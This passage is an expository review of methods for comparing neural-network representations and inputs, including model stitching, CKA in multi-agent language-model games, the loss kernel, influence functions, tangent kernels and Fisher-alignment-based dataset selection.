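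Stitching also ignores activity that the task doesn't need. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and we add 1,000 neurons that produce random noise of the same variance. CKA between the old and new layers is 0.30, but the stitching penalty is zero because the connecting layer can discard the noise. The penalty is also easier to interpret than a CKA score because it is in units of error.

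*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Any such bound has to depend on more than CKA, because CKA can barely change when a representation loses a small feature that encodes the label.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, raised doubts about stitching by connecting small ResNets at points that don't correspond. The combined network could be accurate even when its first part ended at a much later layer than the one it replaced. Since a late layer shouldn't resemble an early one, they suspected that the connecting layer produces inputs that lead to the right answers without reproducing the second network's usual representations.

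Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this suspicion with networks whose features they controlled. They colored the background of handwritten digits, then trained one network to classify the images by digit and another to classify them by color, each ignoring the other feature. They then stitched the color network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same color. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone, so the usual standard would count the two networks as fully compatible even though they rely on unrelated cues.

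The color network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a color network into one trained on gray digits, using plain patches of color with no digit in them. The stitched network was 100% accurate, while the receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own task. The researchers also replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and successfully stitched these into a digit network.

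Larger networks gave similar results. A network trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 76.1% of photos on its first guess. It reached 96.6% when artificial clusters of noise were stitched in before its third block of layers, and 100% when they were stitched in at later positions. A birdsong classifier was 78.0% accurate on birdsong, but its last layer reached 88.4% on photos from ten ImageNet classes that had first passed through an ImageNet network.

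Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds in these cases because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters. Basic linear algebra supports this, because if the average vectors of ten classes are linearly independent, a linear layer can send each of them to any point, including the point that the receiver classifies as a 3 or as a particular bird's song. A layer that treats all image positions alike is more limited. Smith and colleagues also stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked too, especially in the later layers. When they added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell.

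Some combinations failed, such as noise stitched into the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, which gave less than 5% accuracy. A failure is hard to interpret because training may not have found a connecting layer that works. Smith and colleagues also doubt that stitching shows which representation is better, because at some layers each of two networks improved the other, and stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy too.

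Most of these experiments trained the connecting layer on a task the receiver had never learned, which is not how Bansal and colleagues used the method. The experiment with the color and digit networks doesn't have this weakness, because both networks could already classify the images used for stitching. Its result is therefore the best evidence that a low penalty doesn't imply shared features.

Two proposed improvements would make the test stricter. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* distinguishes training the connecting layer on the task from direct matching, in which the layer learns to reproduce the receiver's own activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to ordinary stitching not accounting for the models' invariances, the changes to an input that leave a representation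 the same. The color network's representation stays the same when the digit changes, and the digit network's stays the same when the color changes, so testing both on images with new combinations of digit and color would distinguish them.

### Similar models playing together

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* tests whether CKA predicts how two language models behave together, whereas the tests above all concern what networks do on their own. The study formed 276 pairs from 23 openly available models, including each model with itself, and had every pair play eight games.

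Four games rewarded cooperation. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. In another, each model decided how much money to put into a common pot, which grew by 30% before they shared it equally. The researchers fitted a regression that allowed for some models being better players than others. The predicted number of correctly guessed words was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. Earnings also rose with similarity, whether the researchers calculated CKA on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems or questions about common misconceptions.

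The other four games were creative tasks, such as writing a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree after reading both models' ideas. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct results, but the quality of the results showed no clear trend.

The trends remained after the researchers accounted for differences in the models' general ability. When they controlled for how similar the models' choices were in the three games with numerical choices, representational similarity still predicted cooperation in two, but not in the one where players guess a fraction of the average guess. They also controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. CKA remained the strongest predictor, but its effect on cooperation was then only about 0.06 standard deviations between the least and most similar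 pairs.

CKA was most predictive in the first third of the layers, which the researchers take as a sign that a shared understanding of words matters most. Similarity to the raw input can raise CKA in early layers, so it would be useful to repeat the analysis with that influence removed. The lowest CKA score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3, even though they belong to the same model family. A few extreme activations in one of the models could cause this, as the outlier theorem shows.

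The study compared existing models without varying their similarity while keeping everything else fixed. Models with similar representations may also have learned from similar text, and the researchers couldn't measure how similar that text was. CKA could help someone choose which models to combine, but the results don't show that making two models' representations more similar would make them work better together.

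## Measuring similarity through the weights

A network can represent a feature prominently without using it, or rely on a feature that barely shows in its activations. Instead of comparing activations, researchers can change the network's weights slightly and see which inputs it gets worse at. If the same changes hurt its answers to two inputs, it probably relies on the same weights for both, whatever their activation vectors look like.

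Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a table of similarities within one network, much like a Gram matrix. A researcher can then use CKA to compare two such tables, as with tables built from activations.

### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) turn this idea into a measure in *The Loss Kernel*. They start from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Some properties of the one setting that training finds are arbitrary, so they study the whole region of nearby settings that do about equally well.

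Let w₀ be the trained weights and L(w) the total loss on the training data with weights w. They draw random weights from a probe distribution,

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w₀‖²/2).

The first factor makes settings with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps w close to w₀. The constants β and γ determine how strict these two conditions are. For each draw, the researchers record the loss ℓ(z; w) on every input z they want to compare. The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses over the draws:

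K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)].

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1, so inputs whose losses fluctuate a lot don't dominate.

Suppose three perturbed copies of a network have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a photo of a dog, and 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on a photo of a wolf. The deviations from the averages are −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the dog and −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4 for the wolf. Their products add up to 0.21, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of copies) gives a covariance of 0.105. The correlation is 0.97. If the losses on a photo of a truck are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, their covariance with the dog losses is 0. Three copies are far too few in practice, because unrelated losses could easily correlate strongly by chance.

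If the network handles two inputs with entirely separate weights, their losses should have zero covariance. Suppose the losses on one task depend only on the weights w_A, and those on another only on w_B. The total loss is then L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), and ‖w − w₀‖² also splits into one term for each set of weights. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probe distribution factors into one distribution over w_A and one over w_B. The two sets of weights therefore vary independently, and so do the losses on the two tasks.

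This argument also works if the tasks depend on perpendicular directions in weight space instead of separate weights, because the second factor treats all directions alike. But Adam and colleagues note that single neurons in real networks often serve several purposes, so separate mechanisms may share weights. A covariance of zero also doesn't prove that two inputs depend on different weights.

### What the kernel finds in trained networks

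Adam and colleagues first tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that had learned to add and divide modulo 97 with perfect accuracy. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. Covariances between problems from different tasks were mostly close to zero, while those between problems from the same task were often much larger. A two-dimensional map of the kernel showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster of division problems with the trivial answer 0.

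The test was easy because the two tasks used separate sets of tokens. This encouraged the network to develop separate mechanisms, but it also guaranteed that the weights encoding each token served only one task. The researchers didn't know whether the rest of the computation was separate too. An activation-based measure might have distinguished the tasks just as well.

They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image network trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 validation images. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, so that a terrier is a dog, a dog is a mammal and so on. For each image, they took the 30 images most correlated with it, leaving out those with the same label. These neighbours shared a branch of the tree with the original image more often than expected by chance, especially for images with very specific labels.

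The kernel had almost no structure before training. By step 710 it roughly separated animals from things, by step 1,388 dogs formed a cluster, and finer groups formed later. In another experiment, the researchers gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, which the network could only memorize. The loss on these images varied about twice as much across draws as the loss on the others (2.14 against 1.11). This variance alone identified the mislabeled images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 (guessing would give 0.5).

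The match with WordNet is weaker evidence about mechanisms. Related classes also look alike, so almost any sensible measure of similarity should partly follow WordNet's hierarchy. The mislabeled images are more informative, because nothing in the pictures distinguishes them from correctly labeled ones.

### Sampling and settings

Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 graphics cards. Adam and colleagues drew the weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small step to lower the loss, pulls the weights back towards w₀ and adds random noise. They had to run the network on all the inputs again for each draw they kept.

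The result also depends on γ. An image's neighbors tended to share its colors when γ was low, which lets the weights move far, and its place in WordNet when γ was high. Adam and colleagues used CKA to compare kernels computed with different settings, and found that the kernel was stable for γ between about 900 and 1,500. But stability doesn't make this range correct, and someone who expects the kernel to follow WordNet could choose a γ that makes it do so.

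Labels can create spurious similarity, because noise in the readout weights raises or lowers the loss together on all inputs with the same label. With some settings, ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every input's label, so the researchers left out pairs with the same label. Related labels might cause a milder version of the problem. If the network gives some probability to several breeds of terrier whenever it sees one of them, noise in the readout weights affects the losses on all these breeds similarly.

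A more serious doubt concerns the sampling itself. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied the local learning coefficient of the language model Pythia-1B. This coefficient measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain, and researchers usually estimate it with the same kind of sampling. With standard settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. With a γ high enough to preserve the predictions, the draws depended only on the second factor of the probe distribution and not on the loss, so the method amounted to adding random noise.

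This shows that a researcher should check whether the perturbed networks still give roughly the same answers before interpreting a loss kernel, particularly for a large language model. It doesn't refute the results on Inception-v1, which is a much smaller network with its own settings.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of the weights reflects what a component does. They considered only perturbations that preserve predictions, and used a bracket-matching task to examine 144 components in 154 versions of the model saved during its ordinary training on text. When the predictions became more sensitive to a component's weights, removing that component also tended to do more damage. The median rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but most of it came from a trend shared by the whole model, so this is only modest evidence that sensitivity to weights identifies the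 particular components the model relies on.

### Influence functions and the tangent kernel

The loss kernel can be worked out exactly in a simple case, which shows how it relates to activations. Suppose a network has one output, w · a, where a is the activation vector just before the readout, and its loss is half the squared error. We perturb only the readout weights w. Let e be the network's error on an input (the output minus the target), and let X contain the activation vectors of the training inputs, without centering. If training has minimized the total loss, the probe distribution is a normal distribution with covariance matrix C = (βXᵀX + γI)⁻¹, and for two inputs with activation vectors a and a′ and errors e and e′,

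K = e e′ (aᵀCa′) + ½ (aᵀCa′)².

If γ is very large, C is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so aᵀCa′ is nearly proportional to the dot product used in an ordinary Gram matrix. If β dominates and XᵀX is invertible, C cancels out differences in variance between directions, so small components count as much as large ones, as in CCA. The settings of the probe distribution therefore affect how much small components count, which is also how CKA and CCA differ.

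Activations alone can't provide the errors. If two inputs have the same activation vector but errors of opposite sign, a small enough change to the weights that lowers the loss on one will raise it on the other. The covariance is then negative, as long as the errors are large compared with the changes in output that the perturbations cause.

With β = 1, the first term of K, apart from its sign, is a classical influence function. Influence functions estimate how the loss on one input would change if a training example counted slightly more:

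influence = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of an input's loss and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the total loss. The term γI is there because the Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the whole expression with −Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)], the loss kernel with its sign reversed. They prove that the classical formula is the leading term of this covariance.

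The connection matters because researchers can test what influence predicts. Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image network on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, and the covariances predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, the covariances did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to sampling being harder. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three", had highly correlated losses.

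The kernel's ability to predict the effect of retraining is better evidence than its match with WordNet, although it concerns what the network learns from an example rather than how it computes an answer. Adam and colleagues say that their kernel shows correlation, not causation. To show that two inputs share a mechanism, a researcher would still have to find the relevant components and intervene on them.

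The similarity of two inputs can also reverse during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, giving more weight to the dog example helped it learn the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same change made the sparrow harder to learn. Retraining without the dog example showed a similar pattern. A loss kernel therefore describes one stage of training, and the kernel of a finished network may not show which examples helped each other earlier.

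A simpler measure uses gradients and needs no sampling. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, call two inputs similar if changing the weights to adjust the output for one also changes the output for the other. For a network with a single output f, the similarity is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to all the weights. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a score between −1 and 1. Theorists know this dot product as the neural tangent kernel, which they study mainly in extremely wide networks.

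For networks that don't reuse weights, Charpiat and colleagues rewrite the kernel in terms of activations:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, x′) aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′).

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and λᵢ depends on how strongly the neurons that receive aᵢ affect the output for each of the two inputs. An entry in an uncentered Gram matrix is the same sum over one layer with every λᵢ equal to 1. The tangent kernel thus covers all layers and ignores activity that can't affect the output. *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (2020) combines activations and gradients more directly, by multiplying their tables of similarities entry by entry.

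Weight-based measures also depend on arbitrary choices. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron (including its constant offset) and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged but changes the gradients. It also changes how much a weight perturbation of a given size affects the outputs, so it can affect the loss kernel. Adam and colleagues hope that a future version of the kernel, defined for unlimited data, will not depend on such choices.

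### Comparisons with activations

Adam and colleagues call the relation between their kernel and activation similarity a key open question. The closest tests so far use related measures.

One comes from Timaeus, the research organization where Hoogland works. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) perturbed the weights of Pythia-14M and measured how the loss on each token varied together with a quantity tied to each attention head. This gave every token a list of numbers, one per head. Among 780,000 tokens in context, they found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used for italics, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign shared a cluster.

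Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) matched a feature. They warn against reading too much into this rate, partly because each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate many features. The features also came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so some of the mismatches may reflect differences between the models. The two approaches find some of the same patterns, but this comparison doesn't measure how closely they agree on the similarity of individual inputs.

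Schoenegger and Roth (2026) made a more direct comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They examined 12 methods of scoring how much a training document influenced a language model's output. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. The researchers calculated the similarities between documents under each method, then compared these similarities across methods using CKA, on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on the same kind of information had high CKA with one another. CKA between methods based on different kinds of information was low and depended on the task, although the pattern was stable across models. Chance tends to raise CKA, so it is unlikely to explain the low scores.

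Gradients and activations therefore seem to capture largely different relations among documents. The study didn't include the loss kernel, and low agreement doesn't show which kind of measure is better. Schoenegger and Roth think different kinds of methods do similarly well in applications because they often agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ.

Measures based on gradients don't always outperform similarity between hidden states. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested whether methods of both kinds could match an example to training examples of the same class. Hidden-state similarity did better than influence functions on all three datasets. On two of them, fine-tuning on the training examples it selected also produced better models. On the third, a set of mathematics questions, the models fine-tuned using each method's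 selections did about equally well. Approximating an influence function can evidently lose more information than using the weights adds.

### What activations leave out about learning

Gradients also show how a network would change with further training. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that no measure computed only from activations, including CKA, RSA and SVCCA, can determine this. The theorem concerns two tasks that share a network and a list of possible outputs.

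Training on an input changes the readout weights according to the gradient e aᵀ, where a is the activation vector entering the readout and e is now a list of errors, one for each possible output. For each task, Sweeney writes these gradients as long vectors g and averages ggᵀ over the inputs. This gives the Fisher matrix, which describes the directions in which the task pushes the readout weights. Fisher alignment is the cosine between two tasks' Fisher matrices, so it is 1 if they are proportional. The dot product of two gradients is (a · a′)(e · e′), and the numerator of the cosine is therefore

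the average of (a · a′)² (e · e′)²

over all pairs that take one input from each task.

No formula can convert CKA into Fisher alignment, because two pairs of tasks can have the same CKA but different Fisher alignments. Suppose one task is to label photos as "cat" or "dog" and another is to label the same photos as "indoors" or "outdoors". Both use the same frozen network, so their activations are identical and CKA is 1. Each task spreads its probabilities only over its own two labels, so the errors in the first task are zero for "indoors" and "outdoors", and those in the second are zero for "cat" and "dog". Every e · e′ is therefore zero, and so is the Fisher alignment. When a task is compared with itself, CKA and Fisher alignment are both 1.

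The theorem is unsurprising, because a measure computed without the labels can't reflect how they differ. It doesn't establish how often this limitation matters. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative, and in tests on a vision transformer, CKA's correlation with exact Fisher alignment was 0.43. Still, the theorem rules out a common inference, because even identical activations don't guarantee that training on one task will help with another.

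Calculating Fisher alignment directly is impractical for large language models. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 possible tokens, so a table of the products of their errors takes about 61 gigabytes per task. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, summarizes each task in 4,096 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. To get one of them, it draws random lists of +1s and −1s, r and r′ for the activations and s and s′ for the errors, and averages

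(r · a)(r′ · a)(s · e)(s′ · e)

over the task's inputs. Averaged over the random signs, (r · a)(r · a′) equals a · a′, and the same holds for the errors. Multiplying two tasks' numbers therefore gives (a · a′)² (e · e′)² on average, without ever building the large table.

Sweeney tested whether such scores could predict which of several datasets would be best for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for a given target. One experiment used 100 domains of text, with 24 candidates for each target. Another used questions with a fixed prompt that ended in "The answer is" and changed only the words for the two answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False", so the activations before the answer were identical by design.

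| Score used to choose | Best source found, 100 domains | Best source found, answer words |
|---|---|---|
| FisherSketch | 45.7% | 66.7% |
| Activations only | 46.3% | 20% |
| Errors only | 41.3% | 72.2% |
| Guessing | 4.2% | 20% |

FisherSketch worked in both experiments, so a researcher using it doesn't need to know in advance whether the activations or the errors matter more. On the text domains, however, activations alone did just as well, and even wrong choices made little difference, since the selected sources gave about 98% of the best possible improvement under all three scores. With the answer words, activations alone were useless, and errors alone did slightly better than FisherSketch, equivalent to 39 correct choices out of 54 against 36.

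The activation score in these experiments compares uncentered activations within one model and isn't CKA, although CKA couldn't have ranked the sources either when their activations were identical. The exact theory covers only the readout weights and requires the tasks to share a set of outputs. For tasks with different outputs, Sweeney tried gradient-based summaries of the internal layers, which complemented CKA but weren't consistently better.
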